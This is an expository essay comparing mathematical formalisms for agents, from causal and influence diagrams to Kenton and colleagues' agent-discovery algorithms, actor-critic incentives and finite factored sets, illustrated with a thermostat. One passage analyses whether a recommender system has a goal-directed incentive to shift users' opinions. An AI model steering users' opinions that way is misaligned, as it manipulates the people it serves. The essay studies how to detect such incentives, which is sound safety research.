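# What mathematical formalisms for agents assume about state, interface and composition

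## What does a mathematical formalism commit its user to?

Agent foundations seeks a mathematical account of what agents are and how they reason. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program, or perhaps a thermostat. Most researchers in the field come to it from AI safety. *My research agenda in agent foundations*, an essay from inside the field, compares the missing theory to Newton's *Principia*, which let physicists answer questions about moving bodies, and to the Church–Turing thesis, which made it possible to answer questions about what computers can and cannot do.

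The case for such a theory is partly practical. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, argues that an AI agent is safe only if both its goals and its beliefs are sound. A drone sent to drop a bomb is dangerous because of its goal, but a drone sent to deliver a pizza is also dangerous if its map marks a highway as the customer's address. Measuring goals and beliefs requires defining them, which is hard even for very simple devices. Levine imagines someone wiring a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat now cools the room instead of warming it, and calls for more cooling each time the temperature drops. Nothing inside the thermostat has changed. Deciding whether its goal has changed requires a language in which the device, the wiring and the room are separate things.

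Researchers have not settled on one. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, says that people in the field are still working out which mathematical objects to use. One reader objected in reply that computation may have been a lucky case, and that most intuitive notions have never yielded so neat a theory. The candidates include five formalisms, a formalism being a mathematical language with fixed kinds of object and fixed rules for combining them:

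- causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects;
- factor graphs, which show how a function of many variables splits into a product of smaller functions;
- coalgebras, which are sets of states with a map from each state to what an observer can see there and what comes next;
- polynomial functors, which are lists of possible outputs, each with its own set of inputs that the system can receive while it shows that output;
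- open games, which are pieces of a game with inputs and outputs, ready for joining to other pieces.

Anyone who picks up one of these accepts something about agents in general before describing any agent in particular.

### Ontological commitment

Someone who accepts a theory takes on what philosophers call its ontological commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* describes these as the things that must exist for the theory to be true. In *On What There Is*, Quine (1948) proposed finding them by restating the theory so that all reference falls on words like "something" and "everything", which logicians call bound variables. The commitments are whatever those words have to range over for the theory's sentences to be true. "Some dogs are white" requires white dogs, but no further thing called whiteness. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" requires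 species, which are abstract. Quine treats whether the things a theory requires actually exist as a separate question.

A speaker who dislikes a commitment can try to escape it by paraphrase, but this is often harder than it first appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a philosopher who does not believe in holes. The philosopher can replace "there are holes in this piece of cheese" with "the cheese is perforated". This paraphrase doesn't work for "there are as many holes in this cheese as crackers on this plate", because that sentence is about the number of holes. The philosopher could count the holes' linings instead, since these are made of cheese, but holes and linings do not always match one to one. Talk of goals can be paraphrased in the same way. "The thermostat wants the room warm" becomes "the heater comes on whenever the room reads cold". This is good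 enough for predicting the heating bill, but it gives no ground for calling Levine's chilled room a failure.

Rudolf Carnap's *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* separates questions asked inside a framework from questions about the framework as a whole. "Is the heater on?" is of the first kind, and can be answered by the rules of a language that includes heaters. Whether variables or states are real in themselves is of the second kind, and some of Carnap's followers think the question makes no sense. We can compare formalisms without settling it, by looking at what their users have to treat as existing.

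Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, applied the idea to the descriptions that computer programs reason with. They granted that the philosophers' phrase fits only loosely, since their concern was how to view the world. They compared a representation to a strong pair of glasses, which sharpens one part of the scene and blurs the rest. An engineer can draw a circuit as connected components and assume that signals cross the connections instantly. The drawing is useful, but it doesn't represent the time a signal takes to travel. An engineer who cares about that time has to think of a resistor as material that a wave passes through.

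Davis and colleagues also observed that commitments build up in layers. The designers of Internist, a program for medical diagnosis, first chose to work with frames, which are descriptions of typical cases. They then decided that the typical cases would be diseases, sorted by organ system. Finally, they decided what conditions to list, including whether alcoholism counts as a disease. Only the commitment to typical cases comes with frames, since another team could have used frames and made the other choices differently.

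### Three tests

For comparing formalisms, the general idea breaks down into three questions.

The supply test identifies what a modeller must supply before modelling starts. For example, a modeller needs a list of components before drawing a circuit diagram. The test applies Quine's criterion to the lowest of the layers that Davis and colleagues describe.

The expression test identifies what a user cannot say in the language. Philosophers, following Quine, call the concepts a theory can express its ideological commitments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these are largely independent of what the theory requires to exist. For example, two languages may require the same variables, but only one may let its user ask what would happen if a variable took another value.

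The sameness test is to find which models a formalism counts as the same. Quine used a question of this sort against philosophers who believed in merely possible things. He asked whether the possible fat man in a doorway and the possible bald man in that doorway are one possible man or two, and he saw little sense in talk of entities for which no such question has an answer. Formalisms for agents do define when two models are the same, but in different ways. Matteo Capucci's lecture slides on the mathematics of control systems distinguish what a system is and what it is made of from when two systems are "observationally interchangeable". A formalism can base its standard for sameness on either.

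### A thermostat in a room

Every comparison uses the same small example. At each time step, a room is either cold or warm. A thermostat measures the room's temperature without error and switches a heater on if the room is cold and off if it is warm. The room is warm at the next step with probability 0.9 if the heater is on and 0.2 if it is off, regardless of the room's current temperature.

If *w* is the long-run share of steps on which the room is warm, then *w* = 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.2*w*, so *w* = 0.9/1.7, or about 0.53. A heater jammed on would keep it warm on 0.9 of steps, so the thermostat's rule is not the best way to keep this room warm. The example simply stipulates the rule, and whether the device has a goal depends on what a given formalism counts as a goal.

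Describing the example requires the general notions of state, interface and composition. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) list questions that a theory of systems has to answer, including questions about all three notions. They expect different theories to give different answers.

State is whatever a system carries from one moment to the next that affects what it does later. The room's state is its temperature, while the thermostat has no state because its setting depends only on the present reading. A thermostat that switched the heating on only after two cold readings in a row would have to store the previous reading, which would be its state.

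A system's interface consists of the inputs it can receive and the outputs it can give. The thermostat takes in "cold" or "warm" and gives out "on" or "off", while the room takes in "on" or "off" and gives out "cold" or "warm". The Topos Institute's *Categorical systems theory* (2021) recommends cleanly separating a system's interface from its internals. If systems affect one another only through their interfaces, an outsider needs to know only those interfaces.

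Libkind and Myers fault one family of theories for presupposing that every interface divides cleanly into inputs and outputs. A resistor relates voltage to current, but neither is the input until someone connects a supply. *On the Abstract Structure of the Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory* (2019) describes an alternative that builds larger systems by identifying a variable of one part with a variable of another.

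Composition is the rule for joining two described systems into one described system. The thermostat and the room compose into a loop, since each one's output is the other's input. Composition gets harder when a second device enters the same room. This one runs a cooler and aims for cold. The probability that the room is warm at the next step now depends on both machines:

| | Cooler off | Cooler on |
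|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Heater off | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Suppose one engineer modelled the heater with the cooler off, and another modelled the cooler with the heater off. Between them they would know 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05, but they would have to guess the number for both devices on. Adding the two separate effects gives 0.75, and multiplying the odds gives about 0.65, whereas the number in the example is 0.6. Either the modeller has to describe the room from the start as one component with two inputs, or the rule of composition has to include an assumption about how the effects combine.

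### Objects, arrows and functors

Coalgebras, polynomial functors and open games all draw on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things compose. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow ends at the object where another begins, the two compose into a single arrow. Composing a chain of three or more arrows gives the same result whichever adjacent pair you compose first. Every object also has an arrow to itself that leaves any arrow composed with it unchanged.

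In *Ologs*, Spivak and Kent (2011) give everyday examples of categories. The objects are kinds of thing, and each arrow stands for a question with exactly one answer. There is an arrow from men to numbers because every man has a height, and one from women to persons because every woman is a person. "Has a child" gives no arrow from fathers to children, because a father may have several. A category built on relations would allow it, but Spivak and Kent find such categories harder to reason about. A category also specifies which paths are equal. For example, going from a person to their parents and then to the woman among them is the same as going directly to the person's mother.

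The thermostat's rule is an arrow from {cold, warm} to {on, off}. If arrows may be random, so that each input gives a probability for each output, then the room is an arrow back from {on, off} to {cold, warm}. Together they make an arrow from {cold, warm} to itself, which no longer includes the heater's state. At the next step, a cold room is warm with probability 0.9, and a warm room is still warm with probability 0.2.

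A functor is a map from one category to another that respects composition. Spivak and Kent liken it to a dictionary for translating between languages. For example, a functor can map each road route to its length in kilometres, because the length of two legs driven one after the other is the sum of their lengths. Two different routes of 40 kilometres then become the same number. The Topos Institute describes a functor *R* that takes each circuit diagram to the relation between potentials and currents at the circuit's terminals. It satisfies *R*(*g* ∘ *f*) = *Rg* ∘ *Rf*, where *g* ∘ *f* means *f* followed by *g*, so an engineer can work out how a large circuit behaves at its terminals from how the pieces behave at theirs. However, *R* does not distinguish between circuits that have different insides but behave the same way at the terminals.

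### Commitment or notation?

Some differences between formalisms are only matters of convenience. Writing 0 and 1 for "cold" and "warm" changes nothing, since anyone can translate back and all three tests give the same results. Davis and colleagues similarly say that thinking of a circuit as components and connections is a commitment, while the choice to write these as logical predicates or as Lisp code is a matter of preference.

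Dropping the heater is more serious, because the composite arrow from {cold, warm} to itself gives no way to work out what would happen if somebody held the heater on. The arrow still predicts the undisturbed room exactly as well as the full description does, and the modeller has less to specify. However, the same arrow, with the same probabilities, also describes a room with an air conditioner that runs when the room is warm and stops when it is cold. In that room, the probability of being warm at the next step is 0.2 if the air conditioner is on and 0.9 if it is off. If both machines were jammed on, the heated room would be warm at the next step with probability 0.9, and the air-conditioned room with probability 0.2.

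The line is harder to draw when one language can express what another does. Patrick Hayes argued that most of the theory of frames was "just a new syntax for first-order logic". Davis and colleagues replied that this holds only on a narrow view of representation, one that leaves out what a language leads its users to notice and which inferences it makes easy. William Alston had raised a related difficulty for Quine's paraphrases in 1958, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A paraphrase that is true under the same conditions as the original sentence carries the same commitments, so using it doesn't avoid them, and one that is true under different conditions is not an adequate substitute.

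Quine's defenders can answer that a paraphrase only has to serve the original's worthwhile purposes. This seems right for formalisms too, so whether a paraphrase is adequate depends on its user. Someone who only forecasts the room's temperature can treat the full description and the pair of probabilities as two notations for one thing, but a repairer deciding whether to disconnect the heater needs the full description.

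## How does a causal diagram pick out an agent?

Without the heater in the thermostat example, nobody could work out what would happen if someone held the heater on. People use causal diagrams to answer questions like this. Each diagram depicts a structural causal model, which consists of the variables of interest, a noise variable for each of them, an equation giving each variable of interest from its direct causes and its noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the second variable's equation depends on the first.

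One time step of the thermostat needs three variables. *R* is the room's present temperature, *H* is the heater's setting, and *N* is the room's temperature at the next step. The equation for *H* is the thermostat's rule, which turns the heater on if *R* is cold and off if *R* is warm. The equation for *N* uses a noise variable *E*, a random number between 0 and 1. The room is warm at the next step if *E* is below 0.9 when the heater is on, or below 0.2 when it is off. The diagram is *R* → *H* → *N*.

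An intervention sets a variable from outside the model. To hold the heater on, the modeller replaces the equation for *H* with "*H* = on" and leaves the other equations alone. The room is then warm at the next step with probability 0.9, whatever its temperature now. Intervening differs from observing because forcing the heater on gives no information about the room's current temperature, whereas someone who sees it on can infer that the room is cold. A soft intervention replaces the equation with another rule instead of a constant, as when an electrician rewires the thermostat to heat a warm room.

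*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which runs from predictions to the effects of interventions to counterfactuals. Each step up needs stronger assumptions. One counterfactual question is whether a room that became warm with the heater on would have become warm with it off. In the model above, *E* must have been below 0.9, and the room would have become warm with the heater off only if *E* was also below 0.2. The chance of that is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. If the room instead has two independent noise numbers, one for each heater setting, every prediction and every effect of an intervention stays the same, but the counterfactual probability is 0.2. By the sameness test, structural causal models are therefore very fine-grained, because two different models can agree on every experiment.

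### Decisions and utilities

An influence diagram adds an agent by sorting the variables into three kinds. Chance variables, drawn as circles, have equations as before. Decision variables, drawn as squares, have no equation, only a list of what the agent can observe when it decides. Utility variables, drawn as diamonds, are numbers whose expected total the agent tries to maximise. Once the agent picks a decision rule, that rule supplies the missing equation, and the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model. Hammond and colleagues extended this to several agents in causal games. The diagram of a causal game is called a game graph, and each agent's decisions and utilities share a colour in it.

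A causal diagram marks an agent by giving its squares and diamonds the same colour, without drawing a box around them. The agent's interface is the set of arrows into and out of its squares.

Suppose a modeller draws the thermostat this way, with *H* as a decision and *N* as a utility worth 1 if the room is warm. The best rule is to leave the heater on permanently, which the thermostat does not do. If the utility also includes a penalty for using fuel, following the reading is optimal only when the penalty is exactly 0.7, because the heater raises the chance of warmth by 0.7 whether the room is cold or warm now. At that penalty, every rule is equally good. The thermostat is a poor decision-maker, but the notation still allows the modeller to draw *H* as a square.

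### The mouse on the ice

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) wanted a test to replace the modeller's judgement about which systems are agents. Informally, they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

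Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (*D*), but the floor is icy, so its new position (*X*) matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility (*U*) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese either by moving right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left, so its expected utility is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Choosing left is worth 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. The best choice depends on both probabilities:

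| Moves as chosen | Cheese on the right | Value of right | Value of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The diagram *D* → *X* → *U* has no variable for the probabilities themselves. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each object-level variable with a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule that produces it. The mechanism for *D* is the mouse's decision rule, for *X* the slipperiness of the ice, and for *U* the distribution of the cheese. Arrows can also run between mechanism variables. If somebody changes the probability in the cheese's distribution from 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse knows about the change, the mouse's rule switches from right to left, so an arrow runs from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's.

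The mouse must know about the intervention. Kenton and colleagues make this condition concrete by imagining that the mouse plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones. An intervention on a mechanism lasts through all the rounds, so the mouse can adapt to it. An intervention on an object-level variable happens in one round after the mouse has finished learning, so it cannot adapt. They also show that an arrow between mechanisms can summarise a learning process. In their example, a program repeatedly picks one of several levers and receives a reward, and its policy in the second round depends on what it picked and received in the first. Averaging out the first round's events, and then merging each mechanism with its copy in the other round, leaves a direct arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy.

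### From experiments to a game graph

Kenton and colleagues give three algorithms. The first finds the diagram's arrows by experiment. To check for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter holds all other variables fixed, varies the first variable and observes whether the second changes. The experimenter tests both mechanism variables and object-level variables this way.

The same algorithm then separates what the agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. In the mouse's case, arrows run to its decision rule from both the ice and the cheese. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, position no longer affects anything, and the mouse stops adapting to the ice. This shows that it cared about position only as a means to cheese. The mouse still responds to the cheese's mechanism in the equivalent test, because *U* has no further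 effects for the experimenter to disconnect. But this response would disappear if the mouse's choice had no effect on where it went. An arrow is a terminal edge if it passes both checks, meaning that it remains when the goal has no further effects and disappears when the decision has none.

The second algorithm derives the game graph from the mechanised graph. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, directly or indirectly, get the same colour. For the mouse, this gives *D* as the decision and *U* as the utility. The third algorithm converts a game graph back into a mechanised graph.

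The first theorem proves that the first two algorithms together recover the true game graph, provided that five assumptions hold:

- Each connected cluster of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each.
- Every agent chooses optimally in every situation, including after any change to the mechanisms.
- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch rules without a reason.
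- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its direct causes.

These are strong conditions. Under weaker ones, the procedure still finds a decision if the model includes something the agent cares about enough, some available change would alter the agent's best policy, and the agent can respond to that change. But it may also mislabel other things as decisions.

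The second theorem is that, under the same assumptions, converting a game graph into a mechanised graph and back returns the original. Starting from a mechanised graph, the round trip also requires that every mechanism with an incoming arrow from another mechanism have an incoming terminal edge. Otherwise the mechanised graph contains information that the game graph cannot represent.

One earlier proposal for a safer recommender system was to reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The game graph seemed to show that the system had no incentive to change users' opinions. But if the designers trained the click predictor on past user data, then different user reactions to recommended content would have led to a different predictor, and so to a different policy. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system is then influencing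 users in a goal-directed way. The same game graph also fits a system whose predictor works by some other procedure, so the graph alone can't show whether the design is safe. Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers can trust incentive analysis on a game graph only if no mechanism other than a decision's has incoming arrows.

The first assumption fails in some cases that matter for AI safety. In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences without observing them directly. Because the human and the robot share one utility, the second algorithm colours them as a single agent. The assumption also fails when one agent can affect its own utility only by changing how a second agent behaves. The algorithm then wrongly labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance variables.

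### The thermostat and its designer

Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat case close to Levine's. Someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, which swaps the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, but the thermostat keeps its old rule. Because the mechanism of *N* has changed and the mechanism of *H* has not, there is no arrow between the two mechanisms. *H* is therefore a chance variable, and the thermostat is not an agent.

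However, designers who knew that the device cooled the room would have built a thermostat with the opposite rule. If the mechanism of *H* represents the rule that the designers would install, it responds to the mechanism of *N*. It would stop responding if the device had no effect on the room, because the designers would then have no reason to prefer one rule to another. *H* is now a decision and *N* a utility. The object-level diagram is *R* → *H* → *N* in both cases, but the first case allows only the finished device to respond to an experiment, while the second allows the designers to build it differently. Since the definition tests whether the rule changes, the classification depends on which process the modeller allows.

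The same goes for reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts a system's behaviour to earn more reward. Most trained policies would stay the same if their actions began to have different effects, but retraining in the new environment would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but, in general, not the trained policy. They see this as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

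In response to zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which introduced the paper, Ryan Carey, who had worked on causal games, said he thought the paper lacked a full procedure for identifying agents, because someone must first divide a physical system into object-level variables and mechanisms. Tom Everitt, a co-author, agreed that the formalism relies on this division, but pointed to the repeated game as a natural source for it. Carey also asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Everitt answered by tracing the reflex back to evolution, which would have given humans another one in other surroundings, much as a thermostat "inherits its agency" from its designers. He also suggested a narrower class of "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without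 evolving again.

Commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov argued that a mechanism nobody can intervene on exists only in the modeller's imagination. Leventov added that people can change their policy after a single event, which makes it harder to separate one round's events from the lasting rules. Everitt replied that the experiment only needs to be possible in principle, because the diagrams are mainly valuable for making assumptions explicit. This reasonably defends the definition as a way to clear up arguments, but gives less support to the claim to discover agents from data, since the experimenter has to decide what counts as a mechanism before collecting any.

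### What the modeller has to supply

The modeller must choose the variables, since the algorithms do not select them. Kenton and colleagues ask that an experimenter be able to measure and set each variable and each mechanism one at a time. Each variable's values must cover all the possibilities without overlapping. The variables must also be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. For example, a model of a room could not have one variable for "the room is warm" and another for "the room is cold". Some researchers are trying to do without variables given in advance.

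Object-level arrows cannot form a cycle. The thermostat and the room affect each other, so the modeller has to unroll the loop into a chain of separate variables: temperature now, heater now, temperature next, heater next, and so on. The language has no separate notion of state. The room's state is whichever variable carries influence from one step to the next. If the thermostat waits for two cold readings, the diagram needs an extra arrow from the earlier reading.

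Mechanisms may form cycles, because each player's best rule can depend on the other's. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of two people who want to spend the evening together, though one prefers the opera and the other football. The equations for their decision rules have three solutions: both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each picks at random with particular odds. Kenton and colleagues assume that such equations have only one solution.

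Causal modelling usually also assumes that mechanisms are independent, so changing one leaves the others as they were. For example, altitude affects air temperature by the same physical law however mountainous a country is. A decision rule, however, changes when the ice or the cheese changes. Kenton and colleagues therefore detect agents by looking for violations of the independence assumption. Much of causal machine learning relies on this assumption, and they warn against applying it to data that agents helped to generate.

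Whether a variable is a decision, a utility or a matter of chance also depends on which other variables the model includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint (*B*), a manufacturer builds a thermometer from it (*T*), and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not (*C*). In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. Without correctness, the thermometer is the utility, and the blueprint is a decision chosen to produce a certain kind of thermometer. None of these models is mistaken, because the thermometer's mechanism depends on what the model includes. In the first model it is the way a blueprint turns into a thermometer, whereas in the second it is the distribution of thermometers produced.

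The abstract of the 2022 paper described an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. The abstract of the published version, which Kenton and colleagues reprinted in 2024, adds "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, also treat agency as relative to the variables in the model. In the forum discussion, zac_kenton expected some agency to remain after a switch to coarser variables, though not the same number of agents, and had no results on this at the time. Some switches do remove all agency, because a model with the thermometer as its only variable has no arrows between mechanisms and therefore no agents.

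### The actor and the critic

A dispute about actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, shows why these choices can matter. The critic estimates how much reward each possible action would bring (*Q*). The actor picks an action (*A*), which affects the state of the world (*S*), and the state determines the reward (*R*). The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, *Y* = *Q*(*A*). The critic's utility is *W* = −(*R* − *Y*)², which is highest when the estimate matches the actual reward. The system as a whole seems to aim at high reward, even though neither part does.

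Researchers use influence diagrams to work out what an agent has an incentive to control. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) limits such incentives to variables that the agent can influence within the model, so that the incentives predict behaviour. In the later version of the theory, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it could use that variable as a means to its utility. The variable must lie on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that two influence diagrams can give the same joint distribution under every policy even though only one gives the right incentives.

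In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano privately raised an objection that Kenton and colleagues later reported. A modeller could reasonably draw the actor-critic system with the critic as the only agent and the actor as ordinary machinery. The state and the reward do not lie on the path from *Q* to *W* in that diagram, so the analysis implies that the system is not trying to influence either of them. This is plainly wrong for a system that has learned to earn reward. The objection casts doubt on the method because a reasonable diagram could lead to this mistake.

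Kenton and colleagues replied in 2022 that the diagram was incorrect and that their algorithms would have detected the error. If the critic's estimates change, the actor's rule changes too, so the actor is a second agent with *Y* as its utility. The critic's rule responds to how actions affect the state, and the actor's rule responds to the critic's. The influence missing from Christiano's diagram therefore runs between mechanisms, which a plain influence diagram does not show. But the incentive test was for diagrams with one agent, and the corrected diagram has two. Kenton and colleagues called for a new concept to capture the combined influence of the actor and critic. They also drew a coarser diagram, with a single agent choosing *A* to maximise *R*, in which the incentives on the state and the reward appear as expected. Leventov also preferred a single-agent model of the system, though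 a different one.

Jørgensen and colleagues observed that the 2022 paper gave no argument for the coarser diagram. They supplied one using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. The modeller specifies which detailed variables each coarse variable stands for, and how to translate their values and any interventions on their mechanisms. The coarse model is a valid abstraction if intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention and then applying it to the coarse model.

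The heated room illustrates the proof by Jørgensen and colleagues. Suppose the actor chooses whether the heater is on, and the reward is 1 if the room is warm next and 0 if it is cold. An accurate critic estimates a reward of 0.9 for "on" and 0.2 for "off", so the actor chooses "on". If somebody changes the heater so that it cools the room, the estimates become 0.2 for "on" and 0.9 for "off", and the actor chooses "off". A single agent that maximised reward directly would make the same choice in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for every setting of the probabilities in a two-action, two-state version.

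This result explains why the system as a whole has an incentive to influence the state, and it gives modellers a condition to check before they merge two agents into one. But it covers only interventions that the coarse model can express. Suppose a saboteur fixes the critic's estimates at 0 for "on" and 1 for "off". The actor then switches the heater off, but the coarse model has no critic, so it cannot represent this intervention. The proof also assumes that the critic's estimates are already correct. Christiano's broader worry therefore still partly applies. The incentives that an analyst finds depend on the level of description, and a level that gives a valid abstraction is not necessarily the right one for every question.

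### Groups as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also change the definition of a utility, from a variable in the diagram to a function that assigns a number to each outcome of the existing variables. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. If each agent had a utility variable, the two variables would be linked logically rather than causally, which the rules for choosing variables forbid. Jørgensen and colleagues keep utility variables in their actor-critic model only to stay close to the earlier paper.

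When utilities are functions, any variable counts as an agent, because every rule is optimal for an agent that values all outcomes equally. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if some change to the other mechanisms changes how it responds to what it observes. By this standard, the finished thermostat is at most a trivial agent. They also prove that a coarse variable is at most a trivial agent in the coarse model if none of the parts that make it up ever changes its rule. The proof requires that every coarse intervention corresponds to some detailed one and that the coarse model keeps all the distinctions among the things the variable responds to. Under those conditions, a building full of fixed thermostats is at most a trivial agent.

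Agents that share a goal do not necessarily form a group agent either. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both choose 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. The pair is therefore not a group agent if each makes the best response to the other, but it is if each chooses assuming the other will adapt. By contrast, the second 2022 algorithm gives the same colour to agents that share a utility.

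To test the idea on larger groups, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's total. The researchers varied how much individual citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and worked out the citizens' resulting equilibrium. They then trained a neural network to translate each change in the citizens' preferences into a change in the preferences of five imaginary agents, one per country. If a country behaves like an agent, the equilibrium among the five agents should match the pollution levels in the citizens' equilibrium. They compared the results with a baseline that always predicted the levels from before any change.

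They tried three voting systems. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total benefit. Under median voting, it adopts the median vote. Under random dictatorship, it follows one citizen drawn by lot. The errors are average absolute errors in predicted pollution, added up over the countries:

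| Voting system | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first row is mostly a check on the method, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a national utility of exactly the form the researchers assumed, so a perfect translation had to exist. Median voting is more informative, because a country run that way was not guaranteed to behave like an agent with such a utility. But the citizens' preferences all had the same mathematical form and were drawn from fairly narrow ranges. The random dictator's poor result fits the intuition that a country whose aims depend on a lottery has no stable aims of its own, although Jørgensen and colleagues describe the result more cautiously as a difficulty in learning the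 translation.

### Joining causal models

Merging agents into a coarser model is different from composition, which joins separately described systems. An ordinary structural causal model is hard to join to another model because every variable already has an equation or a distribution, which leaves nothing for the other model to supply. An influence diagram leaves only the agent's rule for each decision unspecified.

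*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) adds the missing connection points. Its structural causal decision models can have root variables with neither an equation nor a distribution, which take their values from outside the model. Two models can be joined at the variables they share, as long as each shared variable is a root of one of the two models. The thermostat becomes a model with the reading as its root, and the room a model with the heater's setting as its root. Joining them at the heater's setting gives *R* → *H* → *N*. To run the model over time, the modeller also specifies which variable at the end of one period supplies each root at the start of the next. Here *N* supplies *R*, which gives the room's state a definite place in the formalism.

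Benthall and Lujan's examples come from economics. A consumer decides how much to spend in one period and lives on the savings in the next, so savings are the bridge between two smaller models. If spending a lot now makes the consumer harder to please later, the bridge must also include past spending. The modeller can solve the later model first when the bridge affects later utilities only through the later decisions and what the agent observes when making them. With 100 possible policies in each model and five values of the bridge, the search then covers about 600 cases instead of 10,000.

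The modeller also has to make memory explicit. In a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent with incomplete information, theorists usually assume that the agent combines all its past observations into a belief. Benthall and Lujan's agents remember only what a memory variable carries forward, and the modeller can limit that variable to two values or penalise accurate memory. So far their definitions cover only one agent at a time.

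The rule about bridges also prevents the two engineers from joining their separate models of the heater and the cooler at the room's next temperature. Each model has its own equation for that variable, so the variable is a root of neither. Before either machine can be attached, someone has to write a single equation for the room that takes both machines as inputs and includes the 0.6 for both switched on.

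## Can the variables and the boundary be left open at the start?

Causal modellers start from a list of variables. Judea Pearl showed that statistics about those variables are sometimes enough to tell which causes which, without experiments. Scott Garrabrant calls this inference "kind of cheating" in *Finite Factored Sets*, an edited talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), he objects that the conclusions depend heavily on the list itself. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom, for example, may reason carefully from the wrong variables.

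One remedy would be to drop the list and consider every variable that anyone could define on the possible outcomes. But many of these would be functions of one another, and Pearl's method handles such variables badly. The thermostat's heater, for example, is on exactly when the room is cold, so the present temperature *R* and the heater's setting *H* carry the same information. Once we know *H*, *R* doesn't help us predict the next temperature *N*, so the method's rules allow no arrow between *R* and *N*. *H* doesn't help either once we know *R*, so there is also no arrow between *H* and *N*. This leaves *N* unconnected, although it depends on both. *Factored space models* (2024), by Garrabrant and others, makes the general point that when some variables are functions of others, usually no causal diagram implies exactly the independences in the data. An experimenter who could hold the heater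 on in a warm room would not have this problem, and Garrabrant makes an exception for experimental data.

Variables like these matter for agents because an agent's picture of the future is a rough copy of the future. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, opens with a chess player whose guess about the opponent's reply influences the move, which influences the reply. If a single variable represents both the guess and the reply, the arrows form a loop, which causal diagrams forbid. Garrabrant wants to treat the guess as a less detailed version of the reply, so the guess can come before the move and the reply after it. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that guesses can be wrong, in which case they are not functions of what happens. Garrabrant answers that two things can be exactly related within a simplified model even if they are not in reality.

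### From worlds to time

A finite factored set starts from a finite set of possible worlds. For one step of the thermostat, a world specifies the room's present temperature and how the room will respond to the heater. The room can respond in three ways. In a mild spell (probability 0.2), it will be warm at the next step whatever the heater does. In an ordinary spell (0.7), it will be warm only if the heater is on. In a harsh spell (0.1), it will be cold either way. Two temperatures and three kinds of spell make six worlds.

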